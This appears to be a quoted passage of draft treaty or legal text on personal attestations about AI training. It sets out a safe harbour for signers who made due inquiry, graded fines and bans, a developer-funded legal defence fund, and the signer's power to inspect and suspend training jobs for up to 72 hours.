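> A signer who made every required inquiry and search, looked into every warning sign they noticed, and listed as an exception anything they could not resolve commits no offense if the statement proves incorrect, including under a party's general laws on false statements. The accuser must prove that the signer failed to do one of these things, judging by what the signer could have known on the signing date. Each exception must name the job, site or person concerned, describe what the signer did about it, and give a date for resolving it. Listing an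 exception does not excuse the developer's own breach. If an exception remains unresolved at the next attestation, the verifier must inspect. A signer who corrects a statement within five days of learning that it is incorrect commits no offense by having signed it, unless they had already committed one of the listed offenses when they signed. The maximum penalty for skipping a required inquiry is a fine of half the signer's yearly pay, and a second offense also brings a ban. The maximum for ignoring a warning sign is a fine of one year's pay and a ban. A signer who read the search results but overlooked a line faces only a fine of up to one month's pay. Only a signer who knew that the statement was incorrect may face prison. The developer must not pay or reimburse any fine. All developers must finance a fund that pays for a lawyer of the signer's choice. A signer convicted of knowingly signing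 an incorrect statement must repay the fund. The developer must let the signer examine any training job, question anyone who works on it, and suspend it for up to 72 hours. Only an independent committee of the board may end a suspension early, and it must send its reasons to the verifier. Nobody may punish a signer for a suspension made in good faith. Every year, the verifier must publish the number of signers investigated, cleared and punished, without naming those it cleared.
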